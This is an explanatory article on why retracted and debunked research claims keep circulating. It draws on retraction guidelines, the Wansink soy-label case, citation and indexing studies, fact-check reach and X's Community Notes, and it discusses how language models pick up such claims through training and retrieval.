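# Why retracted and debunked claims keep circulating, and whether they can be removed from language models

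## What is a retracted or debunked claim, and where does a language model hold one?

A retracted paper is one a journal has formally withdrawn. A debunked claim is one that later evidence has shown to be false or unsupported, whether or not anyone withdrew its source. Both tend to stay in circulation. Researchers still cite retracted papers, doctors and lawyers still rely on findings and rulings that no longer hold, and people who have read a correction often reason as if they hadn't. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from the same papers, news stories and web pages, so they pick up many of the same claims.

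Journals retract papers, not claims. Much of the confusion about this subject comes from treating the two as the same, so this section begins with what each kind of withdrawal does and does not establish.

### The kinds of withdrawal

Many journals take their retraction rules from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a British charity that advises editors. COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) describe retraction as a way of correcting the literature rather than punishing authors, and list eight grounds for it. Only one is that the findings are unreliable, because of major error or fabricated or falsified data. The other seven are plagiarism, publishing the same findings twice without disclosing it, using material without permission, copyright infringement or other legal trouble, unethical research, manipulated peer review, and an undisclosed competing interest serious enough to have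 affected how people interpreted the work.

Most of these reasons for retraction are little evidence of whether the paper is right. A plagiarised paper may report a sound result copied from someone else's work. An unethical experiment can produce accurate measurements. Manipulated peer review means nobody checked the paper properly, which is a good reason to distrust it but not evidence that it is wrong. COPE revised its guidelines in 2025, largely because of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers. Publishers now sometimes retract hundreds or thousands of articles at once, and a batch can include papers by authors who took no part in the fraud. COPE now recommends that editors offer such authors a fresh review before the retraction notices go out, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

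A retraction means that readers should stop using the paper as evidence. They need the reason for the retraction to learn more than that, and some notices include little beyond the fact that the paper was retracted, as COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, complained to Retraction Watch.

A correction fixes a paper without retracting it, and is suited to small errors that do not affect the conclusions. If an honest mistake changes the conclusions but the science still looks sound, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) allows a journal to retract the paper and republish a corrected version. ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* requires the new version to pass further review first.

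An expression of concern is a notice that a paper may be unreliable. A journal issues one, before a retraction or instead of one, when the editor finds the doubts credible but does not yet have enough information to decide. COPE now advises editors to publish one when an investigation will take several months. The inquiry may clear the paper, lead to a correction or retraction, or settle nothing, in which case the notice can stay up indefinitely. Retraction Watch's *When — and how — should journals flag papers* (2018) found that these lingering notices can leave researchers unsure what to make of the paper.

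A failed replication, in which another team repeats a study and does not find the effect, involves no notice. *Retraction of a journal article doesn't make its findings false* (Holden, 2018) describes a project that repeated 100 published studies in social science. Of the repeats, 36% gave a statistically significant result, and the effects averaged half the size of the originals. A single failure can come from chance, too few participants or a change in procedure, so it lowers confidence in a claim without disproving it.

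A claim is refuted when later evidence shows that it is false or has no support. Refutation need not lead to a retraction. ICMJE reserves corrections for errors of fact that should have been recognised at the time of publication. Its guidance excludes "matters of debate and evolving science", which it leaves to letters and new papers. A team can therefore do everything properly, get the wrong answer, and never have its paper marked. ICMJE also accepts that an editor may reasonably decide against correcting a paper that is more than ten years old if its authors or data are hard to reach. The absence of a notice therefore does not show that a paper's claims are true.

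An overruled precedent is a court decision whose legal rule a later court with authority has rejected. In 2022, the US Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, its 1973 decision that the Constitution protects a right to abortion. A sentence giving that right as current federal law became wrong with that ruling. Overruling differs from retraction because it changes what the legal claim describes, whereas withdrawing a paper on food doesn't change the food. It does not prove that the earlier judges reasoned badly, and lawyers still argue about whether they did.

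### The soy-label paper

Brian Wansink, a former food researcher at Cornell University, became well known for experiments on what makes people eat more, such as large bowls, large portions and a soup bowl that never emptied. In 2002, he and S.-B. Park published *Sensory suggestiveness and labeling: Do soy labels bias taste?* in the *Journal of Sensory Studies*. They claimed that a label mentioning soy makes some people think a food tastes worse, even when it contains no soy.

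Wansink, Park and colleagues (2001) had already described the experiment in another journal, in *How soy labeling influences preference and taste*, published in a volume dated 2000. They gave 155 homemakers and students a nutrition bar with no soy in it. The front of the packet listed either "10 g of soy protein" or "10 g of protein", with or without a line about reducing the risk of heart disease. Each person saw one of the four packets, chosen at random. Since the bar was always the same, any difference in reported taste between the groups had to come from the label or from luck. The researchers called this a "Phantom Ingredient" test.

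They could use 142 of the responses. Based on answers about food preferences, they classed 60 people as taste-conscious, 43 as health-conscious and 39 as neither. Among the taste-conscious, those who saw no health claim rated their liking of the taste at 4.0 out of 9 without the word "soy" and at 2.3 with it. With the health claim, the gap almost closed, at 2.9 against 2.6. Across all four packets, the effect of soy on liking was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the effect on willingness to buy was. Among the health-conscious, the soy label had no significant effect on any of the ten ratings.

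That is weak support for a general claim about labels and taste. It comes from one subgroup, with fifteen people per packet, and using ten separate ratings made a chance difference more likely. Wansink and colleagues wanted field studies to test how robust the results were.

In April 2017, the journal's editor in chief, Edgar Chambers, and its publisher, Wiley, retracted the 2002 paper for a different reason. Their notice, *Retraction Statement* (2017), cites only "major overlap" with the earlier article and contains no findings about the data or soy.

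Under COPE's guidelines, a journal that publishes a duplicate should retract it, and the journal that published first should leave its version in place unless there is some other concern, such as the reliability of the data. One purpose is to stop people who pool many studies from counting the same data twice and overestimating an effect. The copy of the earlier article in AgEcon Search, a public library of agricultural economics, carries no retraction mark, so the same finding appears in two papers, one retracted and the other apparently not. Retraction status is therefore a property of a paper and can't be determined from the claim alone.

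Nobody has settled whether the claim is true. Goerlitz and Delwiche (2004), in *Impact of label information on consumer assessment of soy-enhanced tomato juice*, had 100 judges rate three tomato juices, one of them enriched with soy, and showed product information to only half of the judges. The information made no significant difference to how much they liked the juices. This is some evidence against a strong labelling effect, but the product was different, one of the juices did contain soy, and a comparison with fifty people in each group can easily miss a modest effect.

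Wansink's later record is a further reason for doubt. By October 2018 journals had retracted thirteen of his papers, and the allegations included data manipulation as well as recycled text. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* tells editors that they cannot assume the validity of earlier work by the author of a fraudulent paper. But the retractions had different grounds. The soy-label notice concerns copying. BuzzFeed News' *An Ivy League Food Scientist Is Retracting Yet Another Paper* reported that the editors who withdrew a 2016 paper on the shopping habits of World War II veterans wrote that there was "no empirical support" for its conclusions. The American Medical Association's journals issued an expression of concern in May 2018 and later retracted six papers because Cornell could not supply an independent evaluation of them, so no one could vouch for their evidence.

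Holden concluded from the Wansink affair that only replication can show a finding to be false, and pointed out that other researchers had repeated some of the retracted results. In Holden's own meta-analysis, which statistically pooled many studies, doubling the size of a plate raised consumption by 40% on average when people served themselves. (Holden disclosed that Wansink was an editor of the journal issue that carried it.) The logical point is correct, but the comfort Holden took from it is harder to accept. Holden called the thirteen retractions a "blip", partly because half of all findings in the field may fail to replicate anyway, but a poor record elsewhere is no reason to trust these papers more. The 2002 paper on soy labels should carry no weight, and the question it studied remains open.

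### How a model comes to state a claim

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. It calculates those probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To write an answer, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

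The weights get most of their content from pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and, at each position, compare its prediction with the token that really follows. The penalty, or loss, is

loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens)

The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the real token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. The loss doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so the program adjusts the weights in the same way for a sentence from a retracted paper, a sentence from a sound one, or a retraction notice.

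Developers then finetune the model, which means training it further on much smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as example conversations and answers that people or other programs have graded. Finetuning turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, and it can instil habits, such as adding a caution to medical advice.

Every model also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If a journal retracts a paper after the cutoff, the model's weights cannot reflect the retraction. The journal retracted the soy-label paper more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the cutoff does not explain why ChatGPT would miss that retraction.

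Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone. Training leaves only tendencies to continue certain texts in certain ways, so there is no catalogue entry for the 2002 paper that an engineer could mark as retracted. A model may tend to state that soy labels spoil the taste without any trace of where the claim came from.

Many chatbots can also use retrieval, in which a program fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The documents can change the answer, but the model's weights stay the same. Retrieved text can be newer than the model's cutoff, and it can carry a label. ICMJE asks journals to keep retracted articles public and to mark the abstract, the full text and the PDF. A search that finds the publisher's page for the soy-label paper should therefore return the word "retracted", but one that finds the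 AgEcon Search copy of the earlier article returns the same finding without that word.

### Knowing, mentioning and no longer relying

A chatbot needs three abilities to handle the soy-label paper properly, and it may have any one of them without the others. A good result on one ability is little evidence of the rest, so studies of models have to be sorted by the ability they test.

Knowing that a paper was retracted is the narrowest of these. It can be tested by asking the model directly whether, for example, the *Journal of Sensory Studies* has retracted Wansink and Park's 2002 paper. "Knowing" here only means reliably giving the right answer, for sound papers as well as retracted ones. The test has to include sound papers because a model that always answered "retracted" would get a perfect score on a list of retracted papers without being able to tell the two apart.

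In ordinary use, it matters more that a model mentions a retraction unprompted than that it answers correctly when asked about one, since a person who suspects nothing will not ask. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste, and it recommended a retracted paper without mentioning the retraction. ChatGPT might still have identified the paper as retracted if asked directly.

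Ceasing to rely on the claim is the hardest to observe, because a model can use the claim without naming the paper. A snack company might ask a chatbot whether to print "soy" on the front of a packet, and the chatbot might advise against it because shoppers will expect a grainy taste. The answer cites no paper, so it has no retraction to mention, but the claim has still shaped the advice. A chatbot can also report the retraction correctly and then give the same advice a paragraph later.

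A model's replacement answer should depend on why the claim lost its standing. If later evidence has refuted the claim, the model should state that it is false. If a court has overruled a precedent, the model should give the current rule and present the old one as history. Neither response fits the soy-label claim. A model that switched to stating that labels have no effect on taste would be replacing one poorly supported claim with another.

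## How often are retracted papers still cited as sound, and why?

When biomedical researchers cite a paper after its retraction, they don't mention the retraction about 95% of the time. Readers of their articles, and models trained on those articles, therefore get the finding without the warning. Retraction reduces citations on average, but about half of retracted papers still receive new ones a year or more later.

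### What authors write about the papers they cite

The 95% figure comes from Hsiao and Schneider's *Continued use of retracted papers* (2022), the first study of such wording to cover a whole database. They began with the 7,813 papers that PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical research, listed as retracted in August 2020, and collected 169,434 citations to them. Citation counts can't show whether an author knew about a retraction, so they also extracted every sentence citing one of these papers from about two million open-access articles in PubMed Central, a free archive of full articles. That gave them 48,134 sentences, 13,252 of them from articles published after the calendar year of the retraction.

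Researchers differ on how soon after a retraction notice to start counting citations. Some start after one month, some after six, and Hsiao and Schneider waited until the next calendar year. Waiting is fair to authors because many submit their papers before the notice appears, and medical journals take a median of 224 days to publish a manuscript.

The researchers looked for acknowledgements of a retraction by searching the citing sentence, and the five sentences on either side, for words beginning with "retract" or "withdr". They also searched the citing sentence for "error" and looked for articles that cited the retraction notice alongside the paper. They then read every hit to exclude phrases such as "withdrawal symptoms". If an article mentioned the retraction once, they counted every sentence in it that cited the paper as an acknowledgement. Even with this generous rule, only 722 of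 the 13,252 sentences (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. When they counted each pairing of a citing article with a retracted paper once, the share was 4.5%.

The search would have missed an author who called a paper "discredited" without using the word "retracted", so the true share is probably a little higher. Failing to mention a retraction also doesn't prove that an author approves of the paper. But in earlier studies that Hsiao and Schneider reviewed, 119 of 131 later citations to retracted psychology papers were positive, as were 475 of 685 in dentistry. Hsiao and Schneider also found that authors cited retracted papers in much the same places before and after retraction, mostly in the introduction and the discussion, where writers set out what is already known.

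Some authors have good reason to cite a retracted paper. Of the 722 sentences that acknowledged a retraction, 453 cited the paper as related work, 62 as an example of bad science and 35 to explain why a review had left it out. Hsiao and Schneider object only to the other 12,530 sentences, which did not acknowledge the retraction.

In *Propagation of Error*, Cor and Sood (2022) studied 3,029 retracted papers from all fields, not only medicine, and about 74,000 citations to them. At least 31% of the citations came a year or more after the retraction, and about 91% of these later citations noted no concern. Cor and Sood also read a random sample of 100 retraction notices. Major error or fraud contributed to the retraction in 51 of them, and plagiarism, which included publishing the same work twice, was a major reason in 39. So a good part of the citations that noted no concern may pass on findings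 that the retraction never discredited, as a citation of the 2002 soy-label paper would. The 5.4% figure measures how often authors disclose a retraction, so it can't be converted into a rate at which they repeat false claims.

Authors who cite retracted papers have rarely acknowledged the retraction for as long as anyone has measured this. In the late 1990s, John Budd and colleagues traced 2,034 later citations to 235 retracted papers in MEDLINE, the core of PubMed. According to Hsiao and Schneider, 142 of the 1,893 citations the team analysed, or 7.5%, acknowledged the retraction. A 1990 study found 5 in 178. The studies' methods differ too much for these numbers to show a trend.

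The volume, on the other hand, has clearly grown. Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, counted 674 articles from 2005 that cited an already retracted paper, and 13,927 from 2024. Publishing as a whole grew over those years, but not nearly as fast. About one biomedical article in 550 cited retracted work in 2005, and about one in 70 did in 2024. One reason is that there are now far more retracted papers to cite. The Retraction Watch database lists 13,210 papers whose first retraction notice dates from 2023, more than in any year before it, according to Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*

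Most retracted papers are rarely cited after retraction, but a few are still cited widely. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 retracted papers at random and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free index of research. Of the 397 papers in the index, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after retraction. The median paper had one such citation. Together the papers had 2,210, of which 637 went to a single paper.

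### Does a retraction reduce citations?

The best evidence that retraction reduces citations comes from comparisons with unretracted papers. Mohasel Arjomandi matched 11,788 papers retracted between 2000 and 2021 with others from the same journal and year. In each of the five years before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the matched papers. The ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and to 0.47 the year after that. Relative to the matched papers, the retracted papers had lost nearly two thirds of their citations, though they still received about two each per year.

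Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, used a stricter match, comparing each of 5,256 retracted papers with controls from the same journal, year and discipline that had exactly the same number of citations up to the retraction. They followed the papers for five years and found that those most cited before retraction lost the most citations afterwards, both in absolute numbers and generally in proportion, although the proportional difference between the two most cited groups was not statistically significant. Well-known papers may still be cited often after a retraction, but many authors who would otherwise have cited them don't.

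A 2026 preprint by Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland reached a gloomier result, which Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* describes. They studied 172 papers on clinical trials by Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher at Kashan University of Medical Sciences in Iran. In 2019, the researchers behind the preprint had reported all 172 to the journals, alleging unethical conduct, irregular data and results that did not match the study designs. The journals responded in different ways, which created four groups to compare:

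| Journal's response | Papers |
|---|---|
| Retraction | 23 |
| Expression of concern | 38 |
| Another kind of editorial notice | 41 |
| No notice | 70 |

Studd and colleagues compared monthly citations per paper for the papers that had notices and the 70 that had none. In both groups, citations rose steadily, peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined at a similar pace. They found little evidence that any of the three responses had made a meaningful difference.

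Simply comparing citations before and after a retraction notice can mislead. These notices came an average of five years after publication, just when citations to the papers were peaking anyway, so the later fall could be wrongly credited to the notice. Hsiao and Schneider cite an earlier study in which citations fell after retraction for 240 of 250 papers. But most papers lose citations as they age, so without a comparison group there is no way to tell how much of the fall was due to the retraction.

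Jodi Schneider, Hsiao's co-author, told Retraction Watch that she found the Asemi analysis valuable but was not convinced that it applies more widely. Studd and colleagues replied that the trials had appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers, and that people should treat the result as general until someone produces evidence against it. Mohasel Arjomandi's figures, from a sample hundreds of times larger than the 23 retracted Asemi papers, are such evidence, at least for full retractions. With only 23 retracted papers, the Asemi analysis could also have missed a moderate effect. All 172 papers came from one author under suspicion, so researchers who had heard about the allegations might also have avoided the unmarked papers, which would make the groups look alike.

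The larger study also has a weakness, because its controls match the retracted papers by journal and year but not by topic or citation history. Mohasel Arjomandi found that retracted papers from paper mills cluster together in the citation network. If papers from the same mill had been citing one another, some citations would disappear when the mill closed, even if no honest reader had learned of a retraction. Mill closures probably don't explain the whole drop, though, because it is so large and comes so soon after the notice. Retraction probably reduces citations substantially on average, but the Asemi papers suggest that a late or obscure notice may have very little effect.

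### The papers everybody has heard of

Authors who cite a retracted paper are much more likely to mention the retraction when it was a scandal. The best-known case is the paper in *The Lancet* by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism. The journal partially retracted it in 2004 and fully retracted it in 2010. The table below compares it with other cases. The figures marked Tang come from *Some Insights into the Factors Influencing Continuous Citation of Retracted Scientific Papers* (Tang, 2023). Tang took five retracted papers from *Nature* and *Science* and searched for the words "retraction" and "retracted".

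| Retracted work | Later citations examined | Share mentioning the retraction | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wakefield on vaccines and autism, cited 2011–2018 | 502 | 71.7% | Hsiao and Schneider |
| Wakefield on vaccines and autism, cited 2005–2010 | 322 | 38.2% | Hsiao and Schneider |
| Two papers on Covid-19 | 200 | 47.5% | Hsiao and Schneider |
| Stapel and Lindenberg on litter and discrimination | 31 | 38.7% | Tang |
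| Obokata and colleagues on making stem cells with acid | 96 | 30.2% | Tang |
| Lönnstedt and Eklöv on microplastics and fish larvae | 118 | 4.2% | Tang |
| Mayack and colleagues on rejuvenating blood stem cells | 93 | 3.2% | Tang |
| Kumar and colleagues on a gene in lung cancer | 143 | 2.1% | Tang |

Even for Wakefield's paper, more than a quarter of the citations in the later period didn't mention the retraction. The bottom three papers also appeared in *Nature* or *Science*, so publication in a famous journal isn't enough to get a retraction noticed.

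Part of the difference comes from who cited each paper. Of the 31 later citations to the paper by Stapel and Lindenberg, 19 came from the humanities and social sciences, and 15 used the word "fraud" or "misconduct". Many of those authors were probably writing about the scandal rather than litter. The lung cancer paper received 85% of its later citations from research articles, and none of them mentioned fraud or misconduct. Its retraction notice may also have reassured people who read it. The notice explained that the paper was retracted because the cell lines in one experiment could not have been the ones it named, but said that repeats of other experiments had found no further inconsistencies. An author could reasonably keep citing those other experiments, though a reader would still want to know about the retraction.

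### Why authors miss the notice

Most authors who cite retracted work seem unaware that they have done so. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre tested whether telling them would help. They randomly split nearly 16,000 retracted papers into two groups. In January and February 2024, they sent 246,749 emails to authors who had cited papers in the first group. Of the 15,667 who answered a survey question, 80.6% had been unaware of every retraction in their email. People who knew may have been less likely to reply, and some had presumably cited the paper before its retraction, so the result shows that unawareness was common but isn't a clean measure of careless citing.

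The emails had no detectable effect. Over the following year, papers in the two groups received new citations at practically the same rate. The warnings may have missed most future citers, because they went to authors who had already cited the paper, while new citations can come from anyone in the field. The result therefore doesn't show that recipients ignored the emails.

Delay is the simplest cause. In Cor and Sood's sample, half the retractions came within two years of publication, but 28% took four years or more. The papers had received 39,792 citations before the retraction notices appeared. The citing authors had done nothing wrong, but later readers of their articles still found the papers cited as sound. Studd and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their result, that the trials were probably embedded in the literature by the time anyone acted.

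In theory, delaying a retraction can help it spread. Memon and colleagues describe an earlier computer model in which people who meet at random pass on news of a claim, and then of its retraction. Only people who have already heard the claim take an interest in its retraction, and everyone stops passing on news after a while. An early retraction can therefore die out while the claim is still spreading, because too few people have heard the claim, whereas a later one has more people to pass it on. For this reason, Memon and colleagues expected widely cited papers to lose more citations after retraction, and they did. But they tested how well known a paper was, not how long its journal took to retract it. They also warn against applying the model directly to real scientific communities, so it doesn't justify editors being slow to retract.

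Authors also miss retractions because they rely on saved PDFs and copied references. A PDF saved before the retraction has no notice on it. An author who copies a reference from another article's list may not open the paper, and so may never see the notice on the publisher's page. None of these studies counts the citations that arise in these ways, but both would produce the kind of ignorance that DeVito and colleagues found.

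Even people who check whether a paper has been retracted may find no notice. In two studies that Hsiao and Schneider cite, 22% and 12% of retracted papers had no clear label. A third study checked how six databases displayed 150 retracted papers. PubMed labelled all of them, and CINAHL, a nursing database, labelled none. A Retraction Watch reader described downloading the records of 47 retracted papers in bulk from Web of Science, a large commercial database. The only sign of the retractions was an entry in the "article type" field, which did not trigger the retraction alert in EndNote, a reference manager.

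### Why databases disagree

In *Assessing the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources* (2023), Schneider, Lee and colleagues merged the lists of retracted papers from Retraction Watch, Web of Science, Scopus and Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for papers. The merged list had 49,924 entries. Only 1,593 of these, or 3%, were marked as retracted in all four sources.

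That figure overstates the disagreement, because a database can't flag a paper it doesn't contain. A fairer measure counts only the items that one source flagged as retracted and another covered but did not flag. There were 10,512 of these, or 21%. Scopus did worst, leaving 32% of the listed items it covered unflagged, compared with 7% for Crossref and 4% for Web of Science. The team also checked 201 entries by hand and found that 59 should not have been on the list, because they were retraction notices that at least one source had recorded as retracted papers.

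*Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing*, a follow-up by Salami, McCumber and Schneider, extended the comparison to 11 databases and 85,392 items. Agreement between the databases was still low after they allowed for what each one covers. Mohasel Arjomandi found that even the Retraction Watch database, in its October 2026 copy, lacked 3,205 papers that PubMed flagged as retracted, most of them with notices from 2024 or later.

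The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American standards body, has tried to fix this with guidance, known as CREC, on how to pass on information about retractions and expressions of concern. A notice on a publisher's website is of little use to someone searching elsewhere unless the record that databases receive also changes. In a comment under the Retraction Watch article, the Asemi team wrote that Springer Nature and Thieme had posted many editors' notes on the pages of trial reports, but indexing services had not picked them up. The team hoped the NISO guidance would help. Which database to use is still a research question. NISO's *Indexing Retracted Literature* (2024) pointed readers to a comparison of seven databases that aimed, in part, to find which one represents retracted work most accurately.

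Better records alone won't solve the problem. OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of the 397 papers it held from Gracia's sample, yet more than half of the 397 were still cited a year or more after retraction. Checking references for retractions also has to become routine, ideally when a journal receives a manuscript. Cabanac and Weber-Boer recommend that publishers check reference lists before and after publication.

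### How a claim outlives its citation

In 2005, a paper in *Cancer Research* reported that lab-grown human stem cells could spontaneously turn cancerous. The authors later failed to reproduce the result, and other evidence suggested that stray cells had contaminated the cultures. The journal published the retraction in August 2010. By then the paper had more than 375 citations, and by January 2022 it had gained over 400 more, most of which raised no concern about it. Among those that Cor and Sood traced, a 2011 article cited the paper to warn that stem cells can turn cancerous, and a 2012 article described this risk as an obstacle to a treatment its authors had found effective.

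Those articles named their source, so a careful reader could have looked it up. A claim becomes much harder to trace once authors take it from each other. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of a clinical trial report that a journal had retracted for falsified data. The researchers examined 161 citations to 35 articles that had described the trial's methods or results after the retraction. In 23 of those citations (14%), the authors relied on information from the retracted trial without citing the trial report.

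One trial can't establish a general rate, and the researchers followed the chain of citations for only two steps. But ordinary citation is enough to spread a retracted result this way. An author reads that a treatment worked, cites the article that reported it as background, and has no reason to suspect that the claim rests on a retracted trial. Guillaume Cabanac's Feet of Clay Detector, a program that searches reference lists for retracted papers, would miss the trial because the new article doesn't cite it directly. Marking the original paper more clearly wouldn't help either, because these authors may never have seen it.

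Wikipedia exposes a much wider audience to retracted findings. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi and colleagues (2025) matched the Retraction Watch database against Crossref's log of links from Wikipedia to papers, and examined 1,181 pairings of a retracted paper with a page that cited it. They then checked by hand whether editors had corrected the citation. The total is not a count of errors, because a page can cite a retracted paper and explain that it was retracted. It also leaves out pages that repeat a claim without linking to the paper, or that cite only a news story about it.

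Systematic reviews are more influential carriers, because doctors treat them as the strongest kind of evidence. Their authors search for every study of a question and often pool the results in a meta-analysis. The numbers from a bad trial then become part of an average, and people who cite the average cite the review. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, found 1,330 retracted randomised trials and 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from them. They recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials, using the original methods, and estimated how often the results changed:

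| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |
| The effect reversed direction | 8.4% |
| The effect reversed and its significance changed | 3.9% |

Meta-analyses of only a few trials were the most likely to change when retracted trials were excluded. Most results held up, but Xu and colleagues found that 157 guideline documents had used evidence from 68 reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had distorted. Their study included trials retracted for any reason, so some of the excluded data may have been sound. In those cases, a changed result shows how much the review depended on the trial, not that its original conclusion was wrong.

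Reviewers often cite a paper before it has been retracted. Primary Care Notebook, a reference site for doctors, summarises a smaller study of 50 systematic reviews in which most of the retractions came after the review had appeared. Slow retractions make this more likely. *Retracted publications in pharmacy systematic reviews* reports that the retracted papers cited in reviews took an average of 7.0 years to retract, compared with 3.2 years for those that weren't cited. A check on the day a review was published would have missed many of these retractions, so somebody has to check again later. According to Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers*, Cochrane, a leading publisher of systematic reviews, has begun to do this with Retraction Watch data and has found scores of its own reviews that rely on retracted papers.

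## Do corrections reach the people who met the original claim?

Most people who come across a false claim never see its correction, although those who do tend to believe the claim less. A correction can fail because people don't read it or because it doesn't convince them, and researchers measure the two separately. Scientists can look a paper up in a database that flags retractions, but most other people hear about research from the news or social media and never look up the paper.

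### Attention to papers before and after retraction

By the time a journal retracts a paper, most people have stopped talking about it. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2021), in *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers*, tracked online mentions of 3,851 retracted papers across news stories, social media, blogs and reference sites such as Wikipedia. They matched each retracted paper with five unretracted papers from the same journal, with similar publication dates, numbers of authors and author citation records.

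In the six months after publication, the papers that journals later retracted got more mentions than the matched papers on every type of platform, including news outlets known for good science reporting. On Twitter this was true even after the researchers excluded tweets that criticised the paper. But in the two months before retraction, 80.2% of the papers had no mentions at all. Mentions rose again afterwards, mostly because people were discussing the retraction itself. Just before retraction, the retracted papers got no more attention than the matched ones, and the same was true afterwards when posts about the retraction were excluded.

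Peng and colleagues concluded that retraction does little to reduce online attention to bad papers, because little attention remains by the time a paper is retracted. Retraction could still be useful if news of it reached people who had heard the original finding.

Much of a popular paper's audience probably never learns that it was retracted. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* (Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis, 2021) compared 3,097 retracted papers with their retraction notices, using a score that combines mentions in news and social media. The typical paper and its notice both scored close to zero. But 168 papers were popular, with scores above 20, and 156 of these scored higher than their notices. The median gap was 30 points, and ten of the notices got no attention.

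Comparing the scores this way can understate how far news of a retraction spread, because people discussing a retraction may link to the original paper instead of the notice. Serghiou and colleagues could separate attention before and after retraction for only 15 popular papers. Fourteen of them received more attention before retraction than their retraction notices received in total.

A paper can even become more popular after its retraction. Serghiou and colleagues looked at tweets about a *JAMA Pediatrics* paper by Wansink and others on using branding to get schoolchildren to eat healthier food. The paper had four tweets before the retraction and 743 afterwards, none of them negative. Of the later tweets, 742 were retweets of one sentence suggesting that stickers make children choose fruit over cookies.

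Early attention may also help to expose bad papers. According to *Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (2025), journals generally retracted papers faster if the papers had received a lot of attention, and most mentions before retraction were negative. The second result is doubtful because it comes from a program that scores the emotional tone of words and could count a neutral post about a deadly disease as criticism. Serghiou and colleagues examined tweets about eight popular papers and found no negative tweets from before the retractions.

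Retractions of well-known papers get more publicity. Memon and colleagues found that each citation a paper had before retraction was associated with about 0.2 more online mentions in the twelve months around the retraction. But well-known papers also reach more people, so more people need to see the correction.

### Who reads fact-checks?

In *The spread of true and false news online*, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018) found that false stories spread faster than true ones on Twitter. They studied about 126,000 retweet chains from 2006 to 2017, all of stories that fact-checking organisations had investigated. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false story, even after the researchers allowed for differences between accounts. Novelty may be part of the reason, because the false stories differed more from what users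 had seen in the previous 60 days.

The true stories were separate pieces of news, not rebuttals of the false ones, so this result is not direct evidence about corrections. It suggests that a dull correction will have trouble catching up with a surprising claim, but it can't show how many people saw both.

Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, combined surveys with the browsing records of 2,525 Americans from the weeks around the election. They estimated that 44.3% of American adults had visited an untrustworthy news site, and that about two in five of those visitors had also read something on a fact-checking site. But of 111 people who had read an article that a fact-checker had debunked, only three (2.7%) also read the fact-check of that article.

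The sample is so small that the true share could easily be two or three times higher. Browsing records also miss corrections that people hear on television or from a friend. Even so, far fewer people read the relevant fact-check than read any fact-check at all.

### Notes attached to posts

A correction attached to a claim should reach the people who see the claim. The social network X, formerly Twitter, attaches corrections through Community Notes. Volunteers write notes on misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note only if enough raters find it helpful, including raters whose past ratings suggest they have different points of view.

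That agreement is slow and uncommon. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, analysed 1.8 million notes and found that only 11.5% reached agreement. Published notes appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) breaks down the delay for about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median delay was 10.4 hours before someone wrote the first note, and another 7.2 hours before raters reached a verdict. Raters never reached a verdict on 87.9% of the notes.

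In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much this delay matters. They followed 40,078 posts from 2023 with a proposed note, 6,757 of which ended up with a visible one. They compared each of the 6,757 with a weighted mix of posts whose notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the mix had gained views, likes, replies and reposts at the same pace as the real post until its note appeared. Any gap between the post and the mix after that point is the estimated effect of the note.

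| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

Dividing the last column by the one before it gives the share of activity that was still to come when the note appeared. This is about 25% for reposts (11.6 / 46.1) and about 41% for views, so even a note that prevented every later view would have come too late for 59% of views. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of earlier research, gives a higher figure, with a typical post reaching 80% of its audience before a note appears. People who saw the post before then won't see the note unless they come across the post again.

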